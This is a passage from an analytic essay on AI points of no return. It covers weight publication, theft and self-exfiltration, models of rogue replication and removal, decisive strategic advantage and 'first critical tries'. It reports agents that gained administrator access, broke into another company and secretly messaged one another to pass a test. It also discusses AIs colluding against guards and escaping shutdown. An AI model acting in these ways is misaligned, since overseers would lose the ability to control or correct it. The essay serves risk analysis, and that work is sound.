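The good outcome in July also depended on what the agents were trying to do. For more than a week, OpenAI could have stopped them but didn't know it needed to. Agents trying to stay in operation, instead of trying to pass a test, could have used that week to make themselves harder to stop. The incidents are therefore good evidence that people could recover from failures by these models, but weaker evidence about models that would work against the recovery.

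In November OpenAI made its research models easier to stop by introducing Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Raj reports that if Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests and the models stop. A probe that loses its radio link, by contrast, keeps flying without its builders. OpenAI could already take down its released models, which run on more centralised systems, so before Control Room its research models were probably harder to stop than its public ones. Control Room can only stop models that run through OpenAI's systems, and it works only as long as no model can tamper with it. The agents gained administrator access to research computers in July, so its protection from tampering can't be taken for granted.

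### The steps against the four questions

The table applies the four questions about a launch to the three steps, for a hosted model whose weights stay with the company.

| Step | Does it end the company's access? | Is it the first exposure to the conditions that matter? | Does it commit everything at stake? | Does the company know and choose the date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | No | Partly | Only if the model is capable enough | It chooses the start, but not when a dangerous ability appears |
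| Internal use | No | Largely | Only if the model is capable enough | Yes |
| Public release | No | Partly, since users are more varied than staff | Only if the model is capable enough | Yes, and often several dates |

Internal use comes closest to a launch, because the long-running model first showed failures that the tests had missed when it was doing real work. But the company still has access to the model afterwards, and losing access is the main reason for comparing AI to a probe. The company also keeps access after training starts. It can choose the start date, but that date is of limited use as a launch moment, since OpenAI found out that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking by testing it after a good deal of training.

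Whether a step is the point of no return depends on what the model can do, and a model is as capable the day before its release as the day after. Inside the company, it may also have access to the code and computers used to build the next model. A model capable of defeating its developer might therefore have its best opportunity while only staff are using it. Release greatly increases a different danger, that people will use the model to do harm, and staged access is a reasonable response to that. But a review just before release comes too late to address the danger that the model itself will act against people.

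## Weights that leave the developer: publication, theft and self-exfiltration

OpenAI could pause, restrict or withdraw GPT-6 Astra because the weights stayed on computers it controlled. A developer has no such control over a copy on somebody else's computers, which can get there if the developer publishes the weights, somebody steals them, or the model copies itself out. Publication is the clearest irreversible step a developer can take. Whether it is also a point of no return depends on what the model can do and how well other people have prepared for it.

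### What a developer gives up by publishing

Some companies, such as the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, put the weights of their models online for anyone to download. Researchers call these models open-weight and hosted models closed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the two kinds in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* According to the paper, the developer of a closed model can detect and stop misuse, strengthen safeguards when people find holes in them, decide who gets access, and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses these abilities for that model.

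Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded a model that its developer comes to regret releasing. The developer asks them all to delete it, and each independently has a 99% chance of doing so. The chance that every copy disappears is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Anyone who still has a copy can make a thousand more.

After publishing a model's weights, the developer can release a corrected version, but people who have the old one don't have to switch. Publication is more final than a probe launch in this respect, because a probe's operators can still reach it by radio, while the developer has no link to the copies on other people's computers.

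Most of a hosted model's safeguards also stay behind. The developer can't run its filters on someone else's computer or ban a suspicious user from running the model there. Training to refuse harmful requests does go out with the weights, but AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that basic techniques can remove it cheaply. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in 2026, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

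A more durable safeguard is to never teach the model a dangerous skill. AISI cites early evidence that leaving some harmful material out of the training data can achieve this without degrading the model's harmless abilities. It's unclear how well the method works in practice. If it does, people who download the model would have to teach it the skill themselves, which should be harder than removing its refusals.

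Permanence is also part of what people like about open-weight models. A firm that builds a product on one knows that no company can change or withdraw it. Users can run the model privately, without sending data to its developer, and adapt it to their own work. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, needs access to the weights. These benefits are large enough that irreversibility alone can't settle whether a company should publish.

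### How far open-weight models lag behind

People have published many models without disaster, because others could cope with whatever those models did. A more dangerous ability usually appears in a closed model first, which gives everyone else time to prepare before an open-weight model catches up.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. The gap averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into a single score for each model. That is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

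To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking, AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and compared their success rates. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, so the lag was four months. AISI also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

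Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its findings, gives a newer figure for hacking. In October 2026 GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The table lists the main estimates in order.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
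| AISI, December 2025 | General ability | 4 months on standard tests, up to 8 on long tasks |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures use different tests, so the October 2026 figure doesn't mean that open-weight models have started to fall further behind. The true gap may be larger than the general figures. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. AISI suspects that developers who are behind put more effort into doing well on the standard tests.

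A measured lag also covers only the levels that open-weight models have already reached. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI doesn't claim to know when open-weight models will match them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. CAISI and AISI then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, and it helped with attacks without refusing.

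Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones from the day the closed model is released. If companies keep their strongest models to themselves for longer, the lag will look shorter even if open-weight developers are no closer to the best model that exists.

### Whether defenders are ready in time

AISI calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Whether the buffer is long enough depends on the defender. If it lasts four to seven months, a software company that can fix its product in six weeks has enough time, but a hospital that needs 18 months to replace its old machines will be exposed for 11 to 14 months. Neither can start until somebody tells them what is coming, and ideally somebody would also let them use the closed model to look for security holes in their own systems.

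Fixing a security hole can also draw attention to it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks from Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. This worked for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. So defenders need to deliver a fix quickly as well as write it in time.

Publication helps defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted there, calls this overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's argument fits a technology company that can act the same day on what a model finds. Most of the computers that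 matter in an emergency belong to organisations more like the hospital, so I find Papadatos more convincing about the total effect.

Publishing today's hacking tools too early leads to a period in which more attacks succeed. That can be very harmful, but people can still patch their systems afterwards. Publishing a model that could take over would be much worse. The developer would pass its own point of no return for stopping that model on the day it put the weights online. Governments would have longer if the model needed large computing centres that they could close.

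But that extra time may be short. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the best models from a year or less earlier. Once a model that could take over fits on such cards, governments would have to search millions of homes.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that published weights would no longer threaten humanity's existence if people had defences that could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm. Nobody has such defences now, but the post is right that the danger of publishing a given model depends on the world into which the developer publishes it, and so can fall as well as rise.

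### Theft

Stealing the weights amounts to publishing them without the developer's consent, though to fewer people at first. The developer still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft for a long time. A thief can remove the safeguards as easily as someone who downloaded the weights legally.

A thief who wants an advantage over others has a reason not to share the weights, so the police may have only one group to find. Even if the police seize the group's computers, they can't be sure that no other copy exists.

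Theft also removes the lag. Defenders who expect four to seven months of warning are assuming that closed models stay closed. If someone steals the best model on the day its training ends, attackers may use its abilities against hospitals and banks before the developer has told anyone else that those abilities exist.

### What an escaped AI would need

People decide where to run a published or stolen model, but an AI that exfiltrated itself would have to keep its own copies running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "rogue replication" for AI agents that copy themselves, obtain computers and evade shutdown, so that they outlast their original task and run without authorisation. According to the paper, once such agents have spread widely, no one can enforce a shutdown everywhere.

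An AI's weights do nothing until a computer runs them, so to persist, an escaped AI needs computers powerful enough to run it, a way to pay for them or otherwise keep using them, and a way to avoid the people trying to turn it off. RepliBench, AISI's test for these abilities, divides them into four parts: obtaining the weights, obtaining computers, getting a copy running on them, and keeping it running. The first part is already done if the developer has published the weights. AISI built 20 evaluations, with 86 tasks in total, to cover all four.

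In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did better at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining computers and money, than at starting copies and keeping them running. AISI concluded in December 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

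An average of 60% is less alarming than it sounds, but it's not very comforting either. A model with a 60% chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four 13% of the time (0.6⁴). In ten independent attempts, though, it would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether a failed attempt gets the model caught. On a simplified test, a model can usually fail without consequences.

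The 2025 AISI results are also more than a year old, so I wouldn't use them to reassure anyone about the models of late 2026. AISI's testers have since seen the April 2026 jumps in hacking ability, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports self-replication in a controlled test. The paper's discussion warns that there is "no single off switch" once an agent starts spreading beyond the computers it was launched on.

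The ability to escape does no harm unless a model uses it. Models have attempted self-exfiltration in controlled evaluations, some of which used fictional scenarios. Transformer's article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's statement that there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously. In Anthropic's 2026 test incidents, according to InfoQ, the models broke into other organisations but did not attempt self-exfiltration. They believed they were in a simulation, so the incidents are weak evidence of how a model would behave if it knew it was free. A person could also release such an agent on purpose, in which case the agent's own goals would hardly matter.

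### A race between copying and removal

How many copies would there be after a year? Suppose 100 copies are running. Each week they start new copies, which increases their number by a share g, and then defenders shut down a share d of all the copies. If N is the number at the start of a week, the number at the start of the next is

N × (1 + g) × (1 − d).

If the number of copies grows by a fraction g in each period and defenders then remove a fraction d, the population stays level when (1 + g)(1 − d) = 1. It shrinks only if d exceeds g/(1 + g), which is about 9.1% when g is 10%. The threshold is below 10% because defenders remove their share after the number of copies has grown. For example, 100 copies become 110, and removing 10% of them takes away 11, one more than were added.

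| Share removed each week | Weekly change | Running copies after 52 weeks | Weeks until fewer than one is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +4.5% | about 990 | never |
| 10% | −1% | about 59 | 459 |
| 20% | −12% | fewer than one | 37 |

The numbers are invented, since nobody has measured g or d for a real escaped AI, but they show how a small change in the removal rate can decide whether the population grows or shrinks. With 5% removal it grows almost tenfold in a year, and with 10% it shrinks. Even at 10%, defenders need nearly nine years to get rid of it, and the remaining copies keep running in the meantime. In total, the copies run for 100/0.01 = 10,000 copy-weeks, compared with 100/0.12, or about 830, if defenders remove 20%. If each copy can do serious damage in a week, shrinking the population slowly is not enough.

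Late detection makes removal take longer. If nobody notices for half a year, 100 copies grow to about 1,190, and removing 20% a week then takes 56 weeks to eliminate them instead of 37.

So far the defenders have removed a fixed share of the copies, but a team of people is more likely to have a fixed capacity. Suppose the team can shut down 20 copies a week. If the population grows by a tenth each week, new copies exactly replace those 20 when there are 200 copies. Below that number the team can eventually shut down every copy, but above it the team falls further behind every week. An escape that starts with 100 copies reaches about 195 after seven weeks and 214 after eight, so this team's point of no return falls between the seventh and eighth weeks. A government that could quickly send in a second team of the same size would have until the population reached 400, about seven weeks later.

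This date is precise, like a launch date, but nothing visible happens on it. The copies do the same things in week eight as in week seven. Defenders could work out the date only if they knew how many copies were running, which is hard to find out when the AIs are hiding.

### When more copies make better hackers

Growth might also depend on how many copies there are. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, take a model from biology in which animals survive better in larger groups, and apply it to AI agents that break into computers. They count an agent only if it is running and can help to add others, so copying a file doesn't increase the population. If all N agents work together on each attempt, the population changes in proportion to

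κp(N) − μ,

where p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt succeeds, κ is the average number of agents that a success adds for each existing agent, and μ is the share lost during one attempt. The population grows only if p(N) is greater than μ/κ.

Suppose κ is 0.4 and μ is 10%, so the agents break even if a quarter of their attempts succeed. A group of 10 that succeeds 20% of the time shrinks by 2% per attempt, because 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.02. A group of 1,000 that succeeds 30% of the time grows by 2% per attempt, even though the individual agents and the defences are the same. Without cooperation, a larger group has no such advantage, and growth depends only on how good each agent is.

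Crawley and Tanaka conclude that a safe test with a few agents doesn't guarantee that many agents will be safe. They recommend increasing the number gradually in a controlled environment and measuring how the agents' hacking ability grows. They stress that their theory is a toy one and don't expect it to predict real populations precisely. It assumes that the agents never run short of computers and that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one. I expect both assumptions to fail eventually. A large model can run only on certain machines, and the agents would take the easiest ones to obtain first. A thousand agents also leave more traces than ten. These limits may stop the growth, but possibly only after a lot of damage.

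Defenders can also try to reduce the growth rate, g. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that companies register every AI agent when it is created, and that registered agents report any unregistered ones they meet. The paper concedes that such rules can't prevent people or AIs from copying an open-weight model onto computers outside the system, but they can reduce what those copies get from everyone inside it. If this cuts g from 10% to 4% in the model above, the break-even removal rate falls from 9.1% to 3.8%, and defenders who remove only 5% of copies a week end the year with 53 copies instead of 990.

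An escape is therefore recoverable if defenders find it while it is still small enough for them to handle, and remove copies faster than new ones start, before the copies cause a disaster. They must also fix whatever let the AI escape and spread, or a single stored file could restart the spread. A slow, poorly hidden escape by today's models would probably meet these conditions. An escape by an AI that could hide well and quickly find new computers might not, and several escapes could together be too much for defenders even if the AIs never coordinated.

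### What governments could do

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied how a government might respond to uncontrolled AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials advising the President during a global cyberattack. About a week into the game, RAND told them that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's computers for unknown reasons.

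Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and some of these responses were incompatible. So they thought it was very important to identify the attacker quickly. Many thought that current capabilities were insufficient and that an effective response might be nearly impossible because AI agents were already so widespread. They wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan before any crisis.

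An exercise like this shows which measures officials would think of, but not whether those measures would work. The scenario also began when, in terms of the growth model, the population was already far larger than any team could remove, so the officials' pessimism doesn't apply to an escape caught in its first few days.

Vermeer, at RAND, examined three ways the United States might act alone, at short notice and across the world. It could deploy specialised AI against the rogue one, shut down the global internet, or set off a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere or in space to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. *How to kill a rogue AI*, an article about the paper, puts the options in roughly this order of collateral damage and finds none reassuring. One version of the first option is to release "digital vermin", programs that would themselves be uncontrolled, spreading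 through networks and competing with the rogue AI for computing power.

Vermeer deliberately left out more local measures. These would matter most in the first weeks, when a computing company could remove a large share of the copies by closing a few accounts. If the first weeks go badly, the remaining measures would themselves do terrible damage. A government that could shut down the internet may be unwilling to do so over a few thousand copies that haven't yet hurt anyone.

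### Publication and escape as a launch

The table applies the four questions about a launch to the three ways in which weights can leave.

| Event | Does it end the developer's access? | Is it the first exposure to the conditions that matter? | Does it commit everything at stake? | Does the developer know and choose the date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Yes, to every downloaded copy | Partly, since users can now change the model itself | Only if the model is capable enough and defences are too weak | Yes |
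| Theft | Yes, to the stolen copy | Partly, depending on what the thief does with it | The same, but with no warning for defenders | No, and it may never find out |
| Self-exfiltration | Yes, unless it can find and shut down the copies | Yes, since the AI has to survive against real defenders | Only if copies outgrow removal or do irreparable harm first | No |

Publication is the closest match to a probe launch so far. The developer chooses the day it loses access and can hold as many reviews beforehand as it likes. But even if a careful company keeps its model closed, a rival may publish an equally able one six months later. Nobody except the rival would have any more control over that date than over the date of a theft.

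Unlike a probe's builder, a developer whose model has escaped still has an identical copy. The developer can study that copy, test defences on it and look for weaknesses that the escaped copies share, at least until they change. This only helps if the work happens quickly, and because the developer can't choose when an escape happens, it needs staff and a plan ready beforehand.

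## The ability to take over: decisive strategic advantage and the first critical try

An escaped model is most dangerous if it could do something that nobody could reverse. But an AI that capable would be dangerous even if its weights never left its developer's building. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore draw the line between Before and After at the point when AI could kill everyone if it tried, wherever its weights are. Researchers call this kind of ability a decisive strategic advantage, or DSA.

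### Where the term comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". He had in mind an AI project, meaning the developers together with their AI, that gets far enough ahead of its rivals to dictate the future. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) summarises the relevant chapter for an online reading group.

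Bostrom thought the outcome would depend on the gap between the leading project and the next one. In his historical examples, the leaders were a few months to a few years ahead. A lead of a few months might be enough if progress speeds up. Suppose a project's abilities double in eight months, then again in four, two and one. A rival two months behind on the same course has about 84% of the leader's ability after eight months, and only about 35% after fifteen.

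Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote a dissenting section in Grace's summary. New technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate everyone else, and he saw little reason to expect otherwise from AI unless its abilities jumped suddenly. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same arithmetic, a team with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase, so the objection weakens as budgets grow. One reader added that a project could win without outproducing everyone. It might only need to control a well-chosen part of the world economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or to steal wealth faster than others produce it.

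Other readers argued about Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Disease and many local allies accounted for much of their success. Kokotajlo replied that an AI might have allies too. It could advise one side in a world war and be in charge by the time the war ended.

A very capable AI may still lack a decisive strategic advantage. Grace points out that the copies of one program could together outperform the rest of humanity while different owners used them for different purposes, as usually happens with a technology. Nobody could then direct all that ability at a single goal.

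Recent policy writing often applies the term to countries. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a DSA as a state's ability to secure the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that a small lead would be enough. Very advanced AI might give a country a DSA over rivals that have today's AI, but not over rivals whose AI is only slightly behind, especially if military strength still depends mainly on the number of weapons, such as drones.

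Writers also disagree about whether the ability to take over is enough for a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale gives the example of the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up, but Eisenhower balked at the number of people an attack would kill. Pimpale therefore counts an actor as having a DSA only if it might plausibly be willing to use it.

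That makes sense for military planning, since a weapon that a country would never use doesn't help it much. But it works badly for alignment. An AI that would never choose to take over would count as lacking the ability, and we want to distinguish an AI that can't take over from one that can but won't. Writers on alignment usually use the term to mean only the ability of an AI, or a set of AIs, to disempower humanity if it tried, and it has that meaning from here on.

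### From the AI's limits to its choices

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people need to get alignment right on the "first critical try". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found the phrase confusing and tried to work out what it could mean. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, sets out the usual argument in two steps:

1. At some point somebody will build an AI that would succeed if it chose to kill all humans and take over the world.
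2. From then on, people need that AI not to choose this, even though it could.

The first critical try is the first time an AI is able to take over. Before then, any attempt would fail. Afterwards, people are safe only if the AI chooses not to take over, just as people who live with a large dog rely on its temper rather than on a cage.

Yudkowsky's own description also includes an AI that could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Such an AI might not be able to defeat humanity directly, but it could start a process that ends in humanity's defeat. In practice, the ability to gain a decisive strategic advantage matters, as well as already having one.

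Carlsmith doesn't think step 1 is inevitable, and he wants people to try to prevent it. They could do so by spreading power widely and continually improving defences, so that the rest of the world stays strong enough to beat any single AI. This is harder if one AI can get far ahead quickly by copying or improving itself. Pimpale expects large language models to take months or years to become strongly superintelligent, so several projects would probably advance at the same time, with none far ahead.

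There may also be no particular day on which an AI gets a DSA. Carlsmith notes that a takeover attempt succeeds with some probability, so each model in a series might be somewhat more likely to succeed than the last. Suppose a company builds five models whose chances of success, if they tried, are 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% and 95%. If a DSA requires better than even odds, the fourth model is the first critical try. If it requires 90%, the fifth is. If each model has a 5% chance of trying, the first three together carry about a 1.3% risk of a successful takeover, even though they come before the first critical try under either definition.

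An AI might also try to take over before it has good odds. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) describes two AIs that could each take over if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first. For example, an AI might have a 20% chance of success today and a 60% chance next year, but expect a 75% chance that its rival will act before then. Waiting gives it a 25% × 60% = 15% chance, so it does better to try now.

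Such an attempt would probably fail, and people could learn from it, but it might do terrible harm first. Sotala calls the ability to cause a catastrophe that kills ten million people or more a "major strategic advantage". The survivors could still try again, so such a catastrophe would not necessarily be a failed critical try, but the damage would make it harder for them to coordinate against the next dangerous AI.

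### Four kinds of DSA

Several AIs together may be able to take over even if none of them could alone. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage by how many AIs have to act and whether they have to work together.

| Kind of DSA | Example | What a takeover requires | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI improves itself in secret until no army can stop it | That one AI tries | Keep the world strong enough to defeat any single AI |
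| Coordination | The AIs that run several armies agree to turn on their commanders | Enough AIs choose to try, and they coordinate | Depend less on AIs to hold other AIs in check, and stop AIs from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | During a war, AIs in many countries separately seize the systems they run within a few days | Enough AIs seek power at about the same time, with no agreement between them | Become able to contain many AIs at once |
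| Long-term correlation | AIs escape from laboratories in different countries over several years | Enough AIs seek power over a long period, with no agreement between them | Notice and contain each AI before the next one acts |

To tell a unilateral DSA from a coordination DSA, we have to decide what counts as one AI. Carlsmith treats copies of a model as a single agent if they have a common origin and work towards the same outcome in the world. Copies that each care only about what happens to themselves are separate agents. Under this rule, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July would count as separate agents if each cared only about its own test result, even where they ran on identical weights.

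The correlation types are stranger, because the AIs needn't cooperate and might be fighting one another. The danger depends on how long people need to deal with each AI. Suppose two AIs each escape on a random day of the same year, and the authorities can contain only one escape at a time. If containing an escape takes three months, there is a 44% chance that the second happens before they have contained the first. If it takes a week, the chance is about 4%.

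That calculation assumes that the escapes are independent, and Carlsmith gives several reasons why they might not be. A war or natural disaster could make success more likely for many AIs at once. One AI's attempt could also prompt others to act, because they want a share of the gains or expect people to tighten control over every AI once they catch the first. AIs that had never communicated could join a rebellion after it had started. Keeping AIs from communicating can prevent a coordination DSA, but it wouldn't be enough to prevent a short-term correlation DSA.

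A long-term correlation DSA would be worse to live with, since AIs could take over without acting around the same time. It is also easier to avoid, because people have longer to notice each AI and recover. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks people are more likely to lose control before any AI has a DSA, because those who use the most capable AI will find it burdensome to keep humans in control.

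### Using AIs to guard against AIs

People may try to prevent a unilateral DSA by using some AIs to restrain others. For example, they might need a superintelligent security system to stop a superintelligent hacker, or another AI to supervise an assistant whose work they can't follow. Carlsmith argues that this tends to create a coordination DSA instead.

He supposes that somebody eventually builds a powerful AI, Agent A, and that only other powerful AIs, Agents B, C and D, can keep it from having a DSA. The four agents might then be able to take over if they coordinated.

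If A would win unless the others opposed it, then A wins if they do nothing, and this part of the inference is hard to dispute. B, C and D needn't fight on A's side, and the security system only has to ignore a break-in. The doubtful parts are whether people would have to depend on B, C and D, and whether the agents could arrange for those three to do nothing.

Carlsmith lists several things that could reduce people's dependence on powerful AI agents for protection. AI that doesn't pursue goals of its own, or ordinary tools that people can check, could do some of the guarding. In some areas, defence may be so much easier than attack that people don't need the strongest AI to protect themselves. Humans could also do some of the work, perhaps eventually helped by detailed computer emulations of human brains. He still thinks people will probably become dependent on these agents if development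 continues without restraint.

The agents might also be unable to coordinate. A plot may require unmonitored channels, which people could try to deny them. Carlsmith thinks this could be an important defence against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but expects it to be difficult against much smarter ones, especially where people can't understand what the AIs are doing.

Recent events make this defence look harder. In 2024 a commenter dismissed Carlsmith's worry by saying that nobody fears Siri will coordinate to give us all wrong directions to the grocery store. Another reader replied that Siri isn't capable of threatening kinds of coordination. Two years later, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to work separately but had found a way to exchange messages, though only to do well on a test.

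Even agents with a private channel may not trust each other. Suppose B, C and D would each independently report a plot 70% of the time. All three would then keep quiet only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But if they are close copies of one model, they may all decide the same way, and the chance that all three keep quiet could be near 30%. So three guards from different developers, trained in different ways, may be much safer than three from the same developer.

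Carlsmith also compares AIs to groups of people. Nobody today could take over the world alone, but an army could often take over its own country if all its soldiers agreed. He suggests asking how much of our comfort about such groups depends on their members' good intentions, and how much on other things. For example, human plotters have trouble recruiting strangers in secret. Copies of one model might find it easier to recruit each other secretly, since each could predict fairly well what the others would do.

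Overall, Carlsmith thinks it likely that some set of AIs will eventually have a coordination DSA if development continues unabated. He leaves open how hard it would be to keep those AIs from using it.

### Which tries are critical?

A critical try is an attempt whose failure would prevent further attempts. In AI, the people who build and run the system make the try. If the AI could take over but never does, they have still made a critical try, and it succeeded.

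Carlsmith begins with a bottle of water. When he takes a sip, he assumes that nobody has poisoned it. If he is wrong, he dies and can't learn from the mistake, so the sip is a critical try. It isn't worrying, because poison is so unlikely. If the water could at worst upset his stomach, he could buy another bottle the next day. Someone who never wants an upset stomach also has to choose safely the first time, but they could still try another after a bad bottle.

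His next example is a new, small experiment near a supervolcano. If it caused an eruption that killed everyone, nobody could run a second experiment. That makes it a critical try for all of humanity, but we have evidence that an eruption is extremely unlikely. So a try can be critical and still be quite safe. To conclude that the first critical try with AI is dangerous, we also need a reason to think failure is fairly likely.

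In another version, the evidence is less clear, and the scientists put the chance of disaster at 10%. Carlsmith notes that their survival may not depend on doing the experiment well. Perhaps no such experiment could set off this volcano, in which case a careless team would also survive. Similarly, training may not normally produce models that fake good behaviour to gain power later, which researchers call scheming. A developer could then get through its first critical try without knowing how to prevent scheming, though it would have been reckless to rely on that.

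In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability*, one reader offered an asteroid about to hit the Earth as a classic one-shot problem. Another replied that the asteroid is better understood as a time limit, and that a try is critical if making it is likely to prevent further attempts. A superintelligence could stop people from building another one, but a rocket that misses an asteroid doesn't prevent a second launch.

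In the earlier asteroid example, a rocket can deflect the asteroid only if it launches at least two years before impact. The government has one rocket and can build another each year. If astronomers spot the asteroid ten years ahead, and each failure is obvious at once, the government gets nine tries. If they spot it two and a half years ahead, it gets one, and if they spot it one year ahead, it gets none. With only one try, a miss would doom everyone, but only because the next rocket would be ready too late.

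The same commenter describes a version with a critical try, in which people build a shield close to the Earth instead of a rocket. However early they finish it, they can't see how well it works until the asteroid arrives, and if it fails, nobody is left to build a better one.

The distinction affects what people should do. Against a deadline, they can get more tries by building rockets faster or watching the sky earlier. Building faster doesn't help with a critical try, and may leave less time to prepare. People can also postpone a critical try or decide not to make it, but they can't postpone the asteroid. With AI, each developer may face both problems. Its own system could present a critical try that it can postpone, while a rival's progress gives it something like a deadline.

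### The first try or the last?

One critic objects to the term "first try" because the first general AI systems already exist and are too weak to take over. The critic expects people to build many more systems, and learn from them, before any could. If "first try" means the last system people build before they lose power, the critic argues, "last try" would be clearer. The critic also doubts that the try would be entirely humanity's, since AIs would do much of the research behind it.

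The objection is right that the critical system won't be anybody's first attempt at AI. But "last" fits only if the try fails. If it succeeds, people can build more systems, some of which may also be able to take over. "First critical try" covers both outcomes, though many non-critical tries may come before it. Carlsmith's later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* calls it the first "safety-critical" try, which is a little harder to confuse with the first attempt at anything. How much the earlier tries teach people about the critical one is a separate question.

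The critic's other point implies that if AIs do most of the research behind a critical system, the people responsible may understand that system less well than earlier ones, even though they would still bear the consequences.

### A critical try nobody notices

People may not know when the first critical try takes place, whereas a probe's builders know when they have launched it. The surest way to find out whether an AI could take over is to let it try, which is too dangerous. Other tests can show that it writes good attack software or persuades people easily, but people still have to estimate whether these abilities would be enough to overcome the world's actual defences.

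Such estimates can remain uncertain even with decades of hindsight. Under Grace's summary, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945 by attacking Soviet cities with its few atomic bombs. Another thought this unlikely, since the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its factories. They could still disagree because the United States never made the attempt.

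People who underestimate an AI's ability can make a critical try without noticing. Carlsmith expects many safety cases, especially in the near term, to rest on the claim that an AI couldn't do some harmful thing even if it tried. Relying on such a claim to avoid disaster is itself a critical try. Suppose a company concludes that its model can't take over and runs it with light supervision. If the conclusion is wrong, the company has already made its first critical try, and its records will show nothing unusual.

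The builders of an AI don't choose the date when it gains a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). They can choose when to train a model or give it more computers, but its ability to take over also depends on what everyone else does. A war could weaken the world's defences enough to give an existing AI a DSA overnight, with no change to its weights. Several governments could also give it one by putting similar AIs in charge of their armies. People could also improve their defences, so an AI that had a DSA in March might have lost it by June.

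A probe launches once, but Carlsmith warns that AI may involve more critical tries after the first, because people might go on to build an even more powerful AI. The total risk depends on whether later tries are safer. If each try has an independent 2% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in twenty tries is about 33%. If the risk starts at 2% and halves each time, perhaps because each safe AI helps people check the next, the total stays below 4% however many tries there are.

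As with the supervolcano, the 2% might instead be doubt about a single fact that is the same for every model, such as whether a certain way of training produces scheming. The first try would then resolve that doubt, and all twenty together would carry the same 2% risk as one. That would be reassuring only if later models were trained in a similar way and had no better reason to attempt a takeover than the first.

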